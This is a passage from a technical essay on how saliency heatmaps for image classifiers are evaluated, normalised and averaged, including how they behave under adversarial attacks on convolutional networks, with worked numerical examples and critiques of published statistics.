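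Hooker and colleagues' solution is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). It computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains new networks from scratch on the altered images and measures their accuracy. They did this for several shares of removed pixels, with five networks each time. If a heatmap is good, removing its highest-ranked pixels should remove the information that the new networks need, so lower accuracy indicates a better heatmap.

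Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random. Two methods that combine the maps of several noisy copies of an image did much better. One averages the squares of the maps, and the other takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM.

ROAR takes a lot of computation, and it tests new networks, which may learn to use evidence that the original ignored. It can also fail to detect that pixels are important if others carry the same information. A heatmap might correctly mark a dog's left ear, but after that ear is removed, a new network could recognise the dog by its right ear and lose no accuracy.

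Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the blanked area can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. Blanking the area a faithful heatmap highlights removes the object, but a new network trained on the blanked images can still get the answer from the hole's position. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful heatmap gets a bad score.

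Their method, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), fills the hole with values estimated from neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the hole hard to detect. Rong and colleagues found that, with this filling, skipping the retraining did not change the results much and reduced computation by up to 99%. The rankings also depended less on whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first.

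### The advantage of blurry maps

Both ROAR and ROAD tend to favour blurry heatmaps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compares two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs, neither of which uses the network. One removes scattered pixels, and the other removes a single rectangle of the same total area. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks in percent.

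| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| One rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

A random rectangle scores far better under ROAR than randomly scattered pixels, though neither contains any information about the network. This happens because a newly trained network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't guess a large missing region, such as a head, in the same way.

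Song and colleagues then blurred the heatmaps of several saliency methods. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81. Many of the differences were small. The results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its heatmaps are already coarse.

They also prove that a heatmap with no information about the network can score better on a deletion test than a faithful one. In their example, an image has two pixels, and the first alone determines the class. Half the networks rely on the first pixel and half on the second. A faithful heatmap marks whichever pixel the network uses, so deleting the marked pixel removes the class information only half the time. If a heatmap always marks the first pixel, deleting the marked pixel removes that information every time.

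Grad-CAM may have benefited from this bias. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM did slightly better than the method it proposed. When the researchers smoothed their own method's maps, the gap closed. Both methods did much better than integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, for which accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Blur may explain Grad-CAM's small lead, but it's less clear that it explains the larger gap between these two methods and the other two.

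### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by building a task or network where they know which parts of the image matter. Examples include the VGG network that could not use the bottom of the image and the digits with added shapes. Yona and Greenfeld also made pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one of the two determined the label. After training, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso and not the baboon.

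FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images, goes further by letting researchers measure how much each part matters. Because software generates the birds, researchers can remove a beak or a wing and still have a clean image. The change in the network's score shows how important the part was. *ConEx* (2026) uses FunnyBirds, with 500 test images of 50 species, to check whether a heatmap covers all the important parts, whether it covers only those, and whether it differs between classes.

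Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. A network trained on watermarked zebras may still rely on stripes, in which case a heatmap that doesn't highlight the watermark is correct. If the task is impossible without the planted feature, as with the added shapes, high accuracy is evidence that the network uses it. Otherwise the researchers have to remove the feature and check whether the prediction changes. A saliency method that succeeds on such tasks may still fail on real photographs, where the evidence is spread over many weak and overlapping features.

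### Tests with people

Another possible test is whether a heatmap helps people do something they couldn't do without it, such as predicting the network's answer on a new image or finding a shortcut the network relies on. Nourelahi and colleagues consider this one of the most objective measures, but they lacked the resources to run a separate study for each combination of network, training method and saliency method.

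Selvaraju and colleagues ran a simpler test with Guided Grad-CAM. They showed crowd workers maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object and asked which kind each map was for. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation. This shows that people can tell the maps for different classes apart, but not that the maps show what the network used. Guided Grad-CAM is also one of the two methods that failed the scrambling test.

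The students in Bhusal and colleagues' study only rated the maps, so their ratings can't show whether the maps helped them understand the network. Finding a shortcut is harder, and the earlier evidence is not encouraging. Lapuschkin and colleagues overlooked the aeroplane padding when they checked heatmaps by hand, and Delzer and Bender knew their shortcuts in advance. A fair test would need participants who don't know the shortcut, some of whom would see only the images and predictions. It would also include networks without a shortcut, to measure how often people report one anyway.

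### Grad-CAM's place in the rankings

Nourelahi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these methods on convolutional networks, testing nine saliency methods on 12 networks with deletion, insertion and two location tests. One location test checks whether the heatmap's brightest pixel is on the object, and the other checks whether a box drawn from the heatmap overlaps the object's box by more than half.

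Grad-CAM and RISE were the only methods to rank among the best three on all four tests. RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records the network's scores. On the box test, Grad-CAM succeeded for 62.3% of the images, RISE for 56.7% and plain gradients for 47.0%. Grad-CAM took 34 milliseconds per image and RISE about 8.5 seconds. Nourelahi and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for any convolutional network and suggest that the field may have made little progress since 2017.

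The tests agreed much less with one another than this result suggests. The two location tests had a rank correlation of 0.82, but their correlations with deletion and insertion were between −0.10 and 0.18. Deletion and insertion had a correlation of 0.86, which means that a heatmap that did well on one usually did badly on the other, because a low area is good for deletion and bad for insertion. These figures pool ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so differences in the networks' confidence probably explain much of the conflict.

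More recent work has not produced a stable ranking either:

- In the 2024 scrambling tests, no method was consistently best across VGG-16, ResNet-18 and a small digit-reading network.
- *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the rankings from deletion and insertion depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels.
- *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one faithfulness score was often ranked lowest by another.
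- *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that the results also depend on the size of the removed patches and on whether the researchers track the predicted class or the correct one.

Grad-CAM is a reasonable default for quickly producing a heatmap that covers the object. Its high rank is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because two of the four tests measure location and the other two depend on the network's confidence.

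### Deleting pixels from an attacked image

Nourelahi et al. and Bhusal et al. both included adversarially trained networks, but they tested the heatmaps on clean images. Deleting a pixel from an attacked image removes part of the perturbation as well as part of the photograph, which complicates the test.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, and each adds some amount to the difference between two scores, the "airliner" score minus the "dog" score. In the clean photograph, ten pixels on the dog's face add −0.4 each and the other 90 add nothing. The difference is −4, so the network predicts "dog". An attack then adds 0.1 at every pixel, which raises the difference to 6 and changes the prediction to "airliner".

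A heatmap for "airliner" might now highlight the background. If we delete 61 background pixels, the gap falls to −0.1 and the prediction returns to "dog". Deleting 61 random pixels would leave an average gap of 2.3, so the heatmap clearly beats the random control. But the background scenery contributed nothing, and the perturbation was just as strong on the dog's face, so the result doesn't show that something in the background looked like an airliner.

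Restoring pixels to their clean values instead of deleting them would reveal this. Each restored pixel lowers the gap by 0.1 wherever it is, so restoring any 61 pixels will change the prediction back, and choosing them by the heatmap works no better than choosing them at random. Restoration therefore shows where the perturbation matters, while deletion shows where the perturbation and the photograph together support the prediction. Researchers who make their own attacks always have the clean image they need for restoration.

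The other versions of the deletion test also have problems. ROAR trains new networks, and an attack computed on the original network may not fool them. ROAD fills in each deleted pixel from its neighbours, which would keep some of the image content but average out part of the perturbation. Its result would fall between those of deletion and restoration.

The choice of class also matters more under attack, when the predicted class is no longer the correct one. A deletion that lowers the score for "airliner" might raise the score for "dog" or for some third class, so it makes sense to track both the predicted and the correct class. Dividing each curve by its starting value would also help, because an attack can change the network's confidence and thus the area under the curve.

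### Testing an aggregate

Deletion, ROAR and ROAD all test heatmaps one image at a time, even when they average the scores afterwards. An aggregate is meant to explain the network's behaviour across many images, so the most convincing test would be to use it to predict what happens on new ones.

Suppose averaged saliency maps for a set of face photographs suggest that attacks work mainly by shifting the network's reliance from the eyes to the background. Researchers could test this by attacking new photographs and restoring the clean pixels in part of the background. If the claim is right, this should correct more predictions than restoring equally large areas elsewhere. For example, if restoring a tenth of the image corrects 40% of the predictions in the background and 15% elsewhere, the result supports the claim. If both figures are 25%, it doesn't, however consistent the shift in the heatmaps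 was. The control areas should have the same shape as the background areas, since Song and colleagues showed how much shape alone can affect a result.

It would be wise to test the procedure first on an attack whose location is known. Like Xu and colleagues, researchers could confine the perturbation to one part of the face, such as the forehead. They would then keep only the successful attacks and check whether the aggregate highlights the forehead. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust the procedure on an attack such as FGSM, which changes the whole image.

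## What is lost when heatmaps are normalised and averaged

An average of a thousand heatmaps is much less noisy than a single heatmap, but it can be just as wrong. Researchers also usually rescale each heatmap before averaging or comparing it, which removes information that averaging can't restore.

### Noise shrinks but bias stays

Take one cell of a heatmap and write its value for image $i$ as

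$$h_i=t_i+b+n_i$$

Here $t_i$ is how much the network really relied on that cell, $b$ is a systematic error that the saliency method makes on every image, and $n_i$ is noise that averages to zero. The average over $N$ images is

$$\bar h=\bar t+b+\bar n$$

If the noise is independent across images with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\bar n$ has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt N$. Averaging doesn't reduce the error $b$.

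If the true reliance is 0.2, with a systematic error of 0.3 and noise of 0.4 per image, the average over 100 images will be 0.50, give or take 0.04. Averaging over 10,000 images narrows the margin to 0.004, which makes researchers more confident in a value that is still two and a half times the true one. Grad-CAM made a systematic error of this kind when it highlighted the strip of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network could not use.

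*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) studies how quickly such averages converge, for example over copies of one image with altered colours. But when they converge, they converge to $\bar t+b$ rather than $\bar t$.

The $\sqrt N$ rule also holds only for independent images. Chakraborty and colleagues' test sets had five or six photographs per person, and photographs of the same face may share some noise. With five photographs per person and a correlation of 0.5 between the noise in any two of them, 250 photographs would reduce the noise only as much as 83 independent ones.

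Subtracting the attacked heatmap from the clean one removes the bias $b$ only if it is the same in both. If $b$ is 0.3 in both and the true reliance falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the heatmap value falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which is the correct change. But if the attack also lowers $b$ to 0.1, the value falls from 0.5 to 0.2, which is three times the true drop.

Grad-CAM's error can change under attack because it depends on the feature maps and their derivatives, and an attack can change both. In the earlier one-channel example, an attack made the network switch to the opposite corner, but the Grad-CAM heatmap didn't change. At the top left, the true contribution fell from 4 to 0 while Grad-CAM's value stayed at 1, so the error went from −3 to +1.

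Even a constant error is a problem for MOD, because SSIM doesn't subtract one heatmap from the other. For example, if a peak moves to the opposite corner of a 2 × 2 heatmap, NISSIM is 0.67. If the saliency method also wrongly adds an equally strong peak at the bottom left of both heatmaps, NISSIM falls to 0.50, which makes the heatmaps look more alike than they should.

### Harmless jitter and the noise baseline

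Any small change to an image makes its heatmap jitter slightly. When researchers average signed differences, this jitter cancels because +0.1 on one image and −0.1 on another average to zero. A dissimilarity score such as NISSIM is never negative, so the jitter raises the average instead of cancelling.

To see by how much, let the clean and attacked heatmaps contain the same pattern, with variance $s^2$, and give each its own independent jitter with variance $v$. Each heatmap then has a variance of $s^2+v$, but their covariance is only $s^2$. Treating the whole heatmap as one large window and leaving out SSIM's constants, we get

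$$\mathrm{NISSIM}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{s^2}{s^2+v}\right)=\frac{v}{2(s^2+v)}$$

If the jitter has a quarter of the pattern's variance, NISSIM is 0.1, so MOD would be about 0.1 whether it was computed on ten photographs or ten thousand, even though the attack moved nothing.

This matters most for the weakest attack in the face-recognition experiment, which hardly changed the networks' accuracy. Much of its average MOD of 0.127 could be jitter.

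A baseline from random noise would settle this. FGSM changes every pixel's value by ε, so a fair control would change each one by the same amount, up or down at random. Chakraborty and colleagues used the peak signal-to-noise ratio to measure how much noise their attacks added, but they report no heatmap scores for random noise. Before clipping, the control would have the same ratio as the attack, 40 decibels at ε = 0.01 and 20 decibels at ε = 0.1.

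The baseline could change the conclusions considerably. If random noise produced a MOD of 0.11 at the weakest strength and 0.13 at the strongest, the attack's own effect would grow sevenfold, from roughly 0.017 to 0.121, whereas the published averages double, from 0.127 to 0.251. (These baselines are invented, and the real ones could be much lower.) Subtracting the baseline is only approximate, because the effects of jitter and real shifts on SSIM don't simply add up, so it's best to publish the scores both with and without the subtraction.

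### Different behaviour with the same average

Four images each have a watermark in a different corner, and a network relies entirely on the watermark. On a 2 × 2 grid, each heatmap has a 1 in one corner and 0 elsewhere. A second network relies weakly on all four corners of every image, so each of its heatmaps is 0.25 everywhere. The average is the same for both networks:

$$\bar H=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

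The two networks differ in variance. For the first network, each cell is 1 in one image and 0 in three, so its variance is $0.25-0.25^2=0.1875$. For the second, it is zero. A variance map takes very little computation and would let readers see that the first network's average doesn't resemble any single heatmap.

The variance of each cell can also fail to distinguish two networks. One network might rely on the left half of some images and the right half of the others, while another relies on either the top or the bottom. If each half is used equally often, and cells have a value of 0.5 when used and 0 otherwise, every cell has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.0625 in both networks. The networks differ only in which cells are used together, and clustering uses that information.

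MOD has a similar weakness, because it can have the same value whether the highlighted region grew, shrank or moved. The table shows three attacks on a 4 × 4 heatmap whose cells are each 0 or 1, with SSIM simplified as before.

| What the attack did | Bright cells before | Bright cells after | NISSIM | Mean squared difference | Change in average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region grew | 4 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
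| Region shrank | 8 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Two cells moved | 6 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0 |

Lorenz and colleagues used both SSIM and the mean squared difference because the two can disagree, for example when the values change a lot but the overall structure stays similar. These three cases, though, have the same SSIM and the same mean squared difference, so separating them requires the signed change in the average value. Chakraborty and colleagues saw regions expand and shrink in their heatmaps, so this is a practical problem for MOD.

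### What normalisation discards

*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) gives the two usual ways of rescaling a class activation map $f$ to run from 0 to 1:

$$s_{\text{max}}=\frac{\max(0,f)}{f_{\max}},\qquad s_{\text{min-max}}=\frac{f-f_{\min}}{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}$$

Min-max scaling and division by the maximum both discard the strength of the evidence, since even a very weak heatmap will peak at 1. Min-max scaling also discards the lowest value. It turns a nearly flat heatmap with values of 2, 2, 2 and 3 into 0, 0, 0 and 1, as if the network had relied on a single cell. Dividing the same heatmap by its maximum gives 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 1.

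The raw range of heatmap values varies considerably between images, according to *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021), which studies locating objects with networks trained only on class labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that a single outlier can make a rescaled map uninformative by pushing all the other values close together.

An outlier can also distort the comparison between a clean and an attacked heatmap. For example, an attack might raise one cell from 10 to 40 and leave two others at 2 and 1. After each heatmap is divided by its maximum, those two cells fall from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.05 and 0.025, as if they had lost three quarters of their importance.

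Rescaling can also hide a real change. If an attack halves every value in a heatmap, the heatmaps from before and after the attack are identical once rescaled, so NISSIM is 0 rather than 0.18. Chakraborty and colleagues computed NISSIM on what they call raw heatmaps, but they don't say whether their software had already rescaled them.

Skipping normalisation creates the opposite problem, because the heatmaps with the largest values then dominate the average. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) shows this for heatmaps that several saliency methods produced for the same image. Min-max scaling reduced the problem but uses only the minimum and maximum of each heatmap, so the paper also tests methods that use all the values, such as dividing by the sum of the absolute values.

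A compromise is to use the same scale for all images. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) pools the values from a set of heatmaps and uses two percentiles as bounds. Values below the lower bound become 0, values above the upper bound become 1, and the rest fall in between. With bounds of 2 and 10, a value of 6 becomes 0.5 in every image, and a heatmap that never exceeds 2 stays blank. To study an attack, researchers could calculate the bounds from the clean heatmaps and apply them to the attacked ones.

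*Visual-TCAV* tested shared normalisation bounds on maps that show where a concept appears. For each of several artificial tags, it used 200 images with the tag and 200 of the same class without it. Scaling each map separately worked fairly well on images with the tag, but it substantially increased the activation on images without it, because it raises each map's highest value to the top of the scale, however weak the original response.

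Scaling each heatmap separately is reasonable if only location matters. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of saliency methods, does this so that differences in scale can't affect its scores.

### When totals are comparable

A complete method, such as the one Pfau and colleagues used for ink, gives scores that add up to the network's confidence, so scores from different images have a common unit. Rescaling each map to a maximum of 1 removes that common unit.

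Grad-CAM isn't complete, meaning its values don't necessarily sum to the model's output. Even in a ResNet, ReLU removes the negative values, so the totals no longer reflect the class score. If one heatmap has cells of 3 and −2 and another has cells of 3 and 0, their totals are 1 and 3 before ReLU, but both are 3 afterwards.

Completeness may not be enough to compare two networks either. Pfau and colleagues compared the networks trained on the unbiased and ink-only sets using a Wilcoxon test, which compares paired values for the same images. They found no difference between the networks' confidence levels (P = 0.67) but a clear difference between their total saliencies (P < 0.0001). If the maps were exactly complete, the totals would equal the confidence levels. Pfau and colleagues had only empirical evidence that their method is complete, so completeness may hold only approximately. They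 concluded that researchers should normalise the values for each network separately, and for their main comparison they used the mean and standard deviation over all pixels in all images.

Normalising all of a network's heatmaps together keeps the differences between images but removes any difference in overall level between networks. The normalised heatmaps can show that a network puts more saliency on ink than on other pixels, but not that its saliency is higher everywhere than another network's.

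### Heatmaps of different resolution

Two Grad-CAM heatmaps enlarged to the same size can differ greatly in detail. VGG16's last convolutional layer outputs a 14 × 14 grid and ResNet50's outputs a 7 × 7 grid, so each ResNet50 cell covers the area of four VGG16 cells.

Averaging four cells with independent jitter cuts the variance of the jitter to a quarter. In the earlier example, NISSIM would fall from 0.10 on the fine grid to 0.03 on the coarse one if the pattern itself kept its variance. The coarser heatmap would seem more stable only because it has less detail.

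The grid also affects how real shifts appear. If a peak moves by 16 pixels, it moves one whole cell on VGG16's grid, but on ResNet50's grid it may stay in the same cell or cross a border and appear to move 32 pixels.

Jitter alone should have given VGG16 a higher MOD than the ResNets, yet VGG16 had the lowest MOD at three of the four attack strengths. Resolution therefore may not explain its low score, but this is uncertain because the paper doesn't state which layer or grid size it used for MOD. Researchers can reduce the effect of resolution by averaging all the heatmaps down to the coarsest grid before comparing them, although the layers still won't be equivalent because their cells can respond to different amounts of the surrounding image.

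### A statistic that missed the difference

Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, give a recent example of a dataset average that failed to separate clearly different networks. They trained decoders to work out from brain scans which photograph a person was looking at. Each decoder predicted the photograph's representation in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, or in one of four adversarially trained versions of it. The decoder for standard CLIP ranked the right photograph first 20% of the time, compared with 33% for the best of the others.

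To compare what the decoders relied on, Bok and colleagues made occlusion maps for 982 photographs and calculated each map's entropy. They divided it by the highest possible value, so a map with equal importance everywhere scores 1:

$$\tilde H=-\frac{\sum_i p_i\log p_i}{\log(HW)}$$

Here $p_i$ is pixel $i$'s share of the total importance, and $H$ and $W$ are the map's height and width. Average entropy was between 0.986 and 0.991 for all five models and all four people examined. Yet the most important 1% of pixels hardly overlapped between standard CLIP and the other versions, with the shared area less than a tenth of the combined area.

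Normalised entropy was poorly suited to the question. It ignores location, so it stays the same if all the importance moves from the left of an image to the right. It also tends to stay near 1 on large maps. A 224 × 224 map that spreads all its importance evenly over half of the pixels still has a normalised entropy of 0.94.

Other summaries of the same maps did show a difference. When Bok and colleagues reduced the maps to coarser grids by keeping the highest value in each block, entropy fell for the adversarially trained versions but stayed fairly stable for standard CLIP. The range across individual images also differed. For the first person, the lowest entropy was 0.973 with standard CLIP and 0.934 with one of the adversarially trained versions. These models are vision transformers, but the same could happen with any statistic that ignores location.

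### The images and attacks behind the average

An average taken over many saliency maps can reflect the images as well as the network. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) examines saliency maps for networks that trace blood vessels in medical scans. The highlighted blobs were larger and varied more in one dataset than in another. The paper suggests two explanations: the first dataset was noisier, and its vessels were larger and more varied. Someone who saw only the average blob size might have attributed the difference to the networks.

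MOD also depends on the attack. Chakraborty and colleagues' averages don't show how the networks respond to iterated attacks or to other faces. Lorenz and colleagues show their results separately for each attack, which made DeepFool's unusual pattern visible.

Small differences may also reflect the choice of photographs. At ε = 0.1, InceptionNet v3 and ResNet50 have MOD values of 0.296 and 0.292. If NISSIM varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.1, a sample of about 300 gives each average a standard error of roughly 0.006, which is larger than the 0.004 gap between the models. *Does Explainability Transfer?* handles this better by averaging over 1,000 images, releasing the standard deviations, and using significance tests corrected for the number of comparisons.

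### What an aggregate should report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist, which isn't an agreed standard, for studies that use saliency maps and similar methods. The first three items are the network and the exact output to explain, what counts as a feature, and the baseline for comparison. The second item also includes any rescaling, clipping, smoothing or use of absolute values. The next four are how the method represents a missing feature, its path or sampling scheme, its mathematical properties, and the precision of its approximations. The last three are the result of a scrambling test, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known failures that could apply.

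The checklist is mainly for explanations of single predictions, although its first item asks whether the result is an aggregate. A study that averages heatmaps under attack should also report:

- the target class for both versions of each image, the layer, the grid size, and whether the images share one scale
- how the researchers chose the images, how many show the same person or object, and which attacks they used on which network
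- the spread of the scores and some typical and extreme heatmaps, along with the average
- the same scores for random noise of equal size
- changes in the heatmap's total, the size of the highlighted region and its position, as separate numbers

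## Whether a shifted heatmap explains a wrong prediction

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that networks fail under attack because the region involved in the decision shifts. They also attribute VGG16's good results to its heatmaps shifting less, which they say made it less likely to fail.

A shifted heatmap explains a wrong prediction only if the attack made the network rely on the wrong part of the image, this led to the wrong answer, and the heatmap reflects that change. The heatmap can't cause the error, because the network doesn't use it to make the prediction. The shift could instead be a side effect of the attack, or could appear only because the researchers computed the heatmap for a different class.

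### The airliner test

Selvaraju and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 network with an adversarially altered photograph of a dog and a cat. Before the attack, the network gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40 and "tiger cat" 0.1. Afterwards it gave "airliner" more than 0.9999, "boxer" 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ and "tiger cat" 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Yet the Grad-CAM heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

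The tiny probabilities make the loss of evidence for the animals look larger than it was. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and these probabilities mean that the "airliner" score was about 46 higher than the "boxer" score. The attack could have produced most of that gap by raising the "airliner" score while barely changing the "boxer" score, in which case we would expect the "boxer" heatmap to shift little.

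At least one of the two animals' scores must have changed by 5 or more, though. "Boxer" was ahead of "tiger cat" by ln(0.40/0.1) ≈ 1.4 before the attack and behind it by about 8.7 afterwards, a change of about 10. Both heatmaps still highlighted their animals, but rescaling would hide it if either heatmap had become much weaker.

This is a single photograph, and Selvaraju and colleagues didn't show a heatmap for "airliner", so we don't know where the evidence for the wrong answer was. But the example shows that a network can be completely wrong while the heatmaps for the correct classes stay on the right objects.

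### When the target class changes too

Many researchers compute each heatmap for whatever class the network predicts. Let $H(x,c)$ be the heatmap of image $x$ for class $c$, with $x'$ for the attacked image, $t$ for the true class and $w$ for the wrong one. After a successful attack, the comparison is between $H(x,t)$ and $H(x',w)$, and the difference has two parts:

$$H(x',w)-H(x,t)=\big[H(x,w)-H(x,t)\big]+\big[H(x',w)-H(x,w)\big]$$

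The first part is the difference between the two classes' heatmaps on the clean photograph, which would exist without an attack. Only the second part is an effect of the attack.

The first part can be large. In the Keras example with the chow and the Egyptian cat, the two scores were only 0.23 apart, so a very weak attack might reverse their order. The heatmap for the predicted class would then move from the dog to the cat because the prediction changed, even if the attack barely altered either class's own heatmap. On a 2 × 2 grid with the animals in opposite corners, NISSIM would be 0.67.

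Using the true class for both images avoids this problem but can miss evidence that the attack created for the wrong class. The safest design is to compute heatmaps for both classes on both images.

### Heatmaps for the true and the wrong class

*Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021) used this design with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. It compared PGD, which changes every pixel slightly, with Pixel Attack, which changes a few pixels a lot. The table shows how the Grad-CAM heatmaps at the last convolutional layer changed.

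| Target class | PGD | Pixel Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class (true before the attack, wrong after it) | Stays in the same region | Moves towards the changed pixels or away from them |
| True class | Strongly distorted | Changes very little |
| Wrong class | Moves close to where the true class's heatmap was | Accounts for most of the change |

The comparison between the attacks therefore depends on the target class. An average such as MOD would probably be low for PGD and high for Pixel Attack if the heatmaps are for the predicted class, and the reverse if they are for the true class. Chakraborty and colleagues don't say which class they used, so it is unclear how to interpret their averages.

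PGD fooled the network without moving the heatmap for its prediction, which counts against the idea that networks fail because they focus on the wrong part of the image. Kotyan and Vargas conclude that this attack manipulates the activations inside the network and leaves the region of interest intact, which fits the view that attacks change features more than locations. They still argue that adversarial examples in general work by diverting the network's attention, but only the Pixel Attack results lend much support to that claim.

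Their evidence is a set of example pictures from one network, without scores. The two attacks also differ in more than the number of pixels they change, because PGD uses the network's gradients and Pixel Attack uses only its outputs. The heatmaps for the true class were distorted under PGD, but in the airliner test they stayed on the animals. The two experiments used different networks and images, and neither shows which outcome is more common.

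### Heatmaps that hardly changed

In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, Gu and Tresp (2019) attacked a VGG16 on ImageNet photographs with FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a very small change that fools the network. They computed a heatmap for the predicted class of each clean image and of its attacked version. The two heatmaps looked the same with every existing saliency method they tried.

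Gu and Tresp treat a stable heatmap as a defect, although Selvaraju and colleagues had treated it as a strength. The difference is reasonable, because Selvaraju and colleagues kept the target class fixed, whereas Gu and Tresp changed it along with the image and still got the same heatmap. A heatmap that looks the same for "sheepdog" and for a wrong answer can't explain why the network changed its prediction.

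Researchers tested guided backpropagation on a VGG16 network fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC 2012, using photographs with several kinds of object. The heatmaps for two classes in the same photograph had zeros at nearly the same pixels. Their average values differed, in some pairs by as much as 80% of the larger average, but the usual rescaling hides this difference.

Their remedy divides each heatmap by its total, subtracts one from the other and keeps the positive values:

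$$D^k=\max\left(0,\ \frac{s^k}{|s^k|}-\frac{s^m}{|s^m|}\right)$$

Here $s^k$ and $s^m$ are the heatmaps for classes $k$ and $m$, and $|s^k|$ and $|s^m|$ are their totals. Gu and Tresp do this separately for each colour channel.

Suppose the heatmap for "sheepdog" has values of 5 on the head, 3 on the body and 2 on the background, while the heatmap for the wrong class has 8, 7 and 5. Both peak at the head. Dividing each value by its heatmap's total gives shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for "sheepdog" and 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 for the wrong class. Subtracting the shares leaves 0.1 on the head for "sheepdog", and 0.05 each on the body and background for the wrong class.

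The corrected heatmaps showed this kind of pattern for a photograph of a sheepdog, highlighting the head in the clean image but the background and parts of the body in the attacked versions. Gu and Tresp also compared failed and successful attacks on a photograph of a vulture. The heatmap still highlighted the bird's head after failed attacks, but it highlighted the wings after a successful attack made the network classify the bird as a kite.

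The heatmap after the successful attack was for "kite", while the others were for "vulture". A heatmap for "kite" on the clean photograph might have highlighted the wings as well, so the apparent link between the shift and the failure may only reflect the change of class.

### MOD compared with lost accuracy

The face-recognition experiment provides enough data to check whether larger heatmap shifts accompany more mistakes. The table uses the accuracy figures without preprocessing (296 photographs). The second column gives MOD at the weakest attack as a share of MOD at the strongest.

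| Network | Share of final MOD at ε = 0.01 | Photographs lost at ε = 0.01 | MOD at ε = 0.1 | Photographs lost at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 78% | 1 | 0.127 | 6 |
| ResNet50 | 44% | 4 gained | 0.292 | 59 |
| ResNet101 | 32% | 4 gained | 0.262 | 86 |
| InceptionNet v3 | 54% | 0 | 0.296 | 187 |
| XceptionNet | 58% | 0 | 0.280 | 107 |

At ε = 0.01, InceptionNet v3 and XceptionNet have already reached more than half of their final shift, but their accuracy hasn't changed. At ε = 0.1, ResNet50 and InceptionNet v3 have almost the same MOD, but ResNet50 has lost 20 percentage points of accuracy and InceptionNet v3 has lost 63. Sampling error from the small test set is only about 4 points, too little to explain the 43-point gap. With preprocessing, ResNet50 loses 19 points and InceptionNet v3 loses 55.

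InceptionNet v3 is the clearest case. Between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, its MOD rises only from 0.276 to 0.296, while its accuracy falls from 57% to 25%. Between ε = 0.075 and ε = 0.1, MOD falls very slightly, and the network classifies 29 fewer photographs correctly.

Across the five networks, MOD at ε = 0.1 has a correlation of 0.74 with the accuracy lost. Without VGG16 the correlation is 0.42, and four networks are far too few to support a conclusion. The apparent link between MOD and accuracy loss therefore depends heavily on VGG16, whose heatmaps and predictions may both have stayed stable only because the perturbations came from ResNet50.

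Within each network, stronger attacks mostly produce both larger heatmap shifts and more mistakes. We would expect this if the shifts caused the mistakes, but also if attack strength (ε) increased both independently.

The averages even put a rough limit on how much of the shift can belong to the mistakes. ResNet50 misclassified 87 of the 296 photographs at ε = 0.1. Suppose the attacked heatmaps of all 87 had nothing in common with the clean ones, which gives a NISSIM of 0.5. The average $m$ for the 209 photographs it still got right then follows from

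$$0.292\times 296=0.5\times 87+209\,m$$

which gives $m\approx 0.21$. That is well above VGG16's MOD at any attack strength, on photographs where ResNet50 gave the right answer. (If Chakraborty and colleagues computed MOD on the preprocessed photographs, the figure is 0.22.) Part of this is probably harmless jitter, which a random-noise baseline would reveal. Either way, shifts of this size are compatible with correct predictions.

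### What a causal test needs

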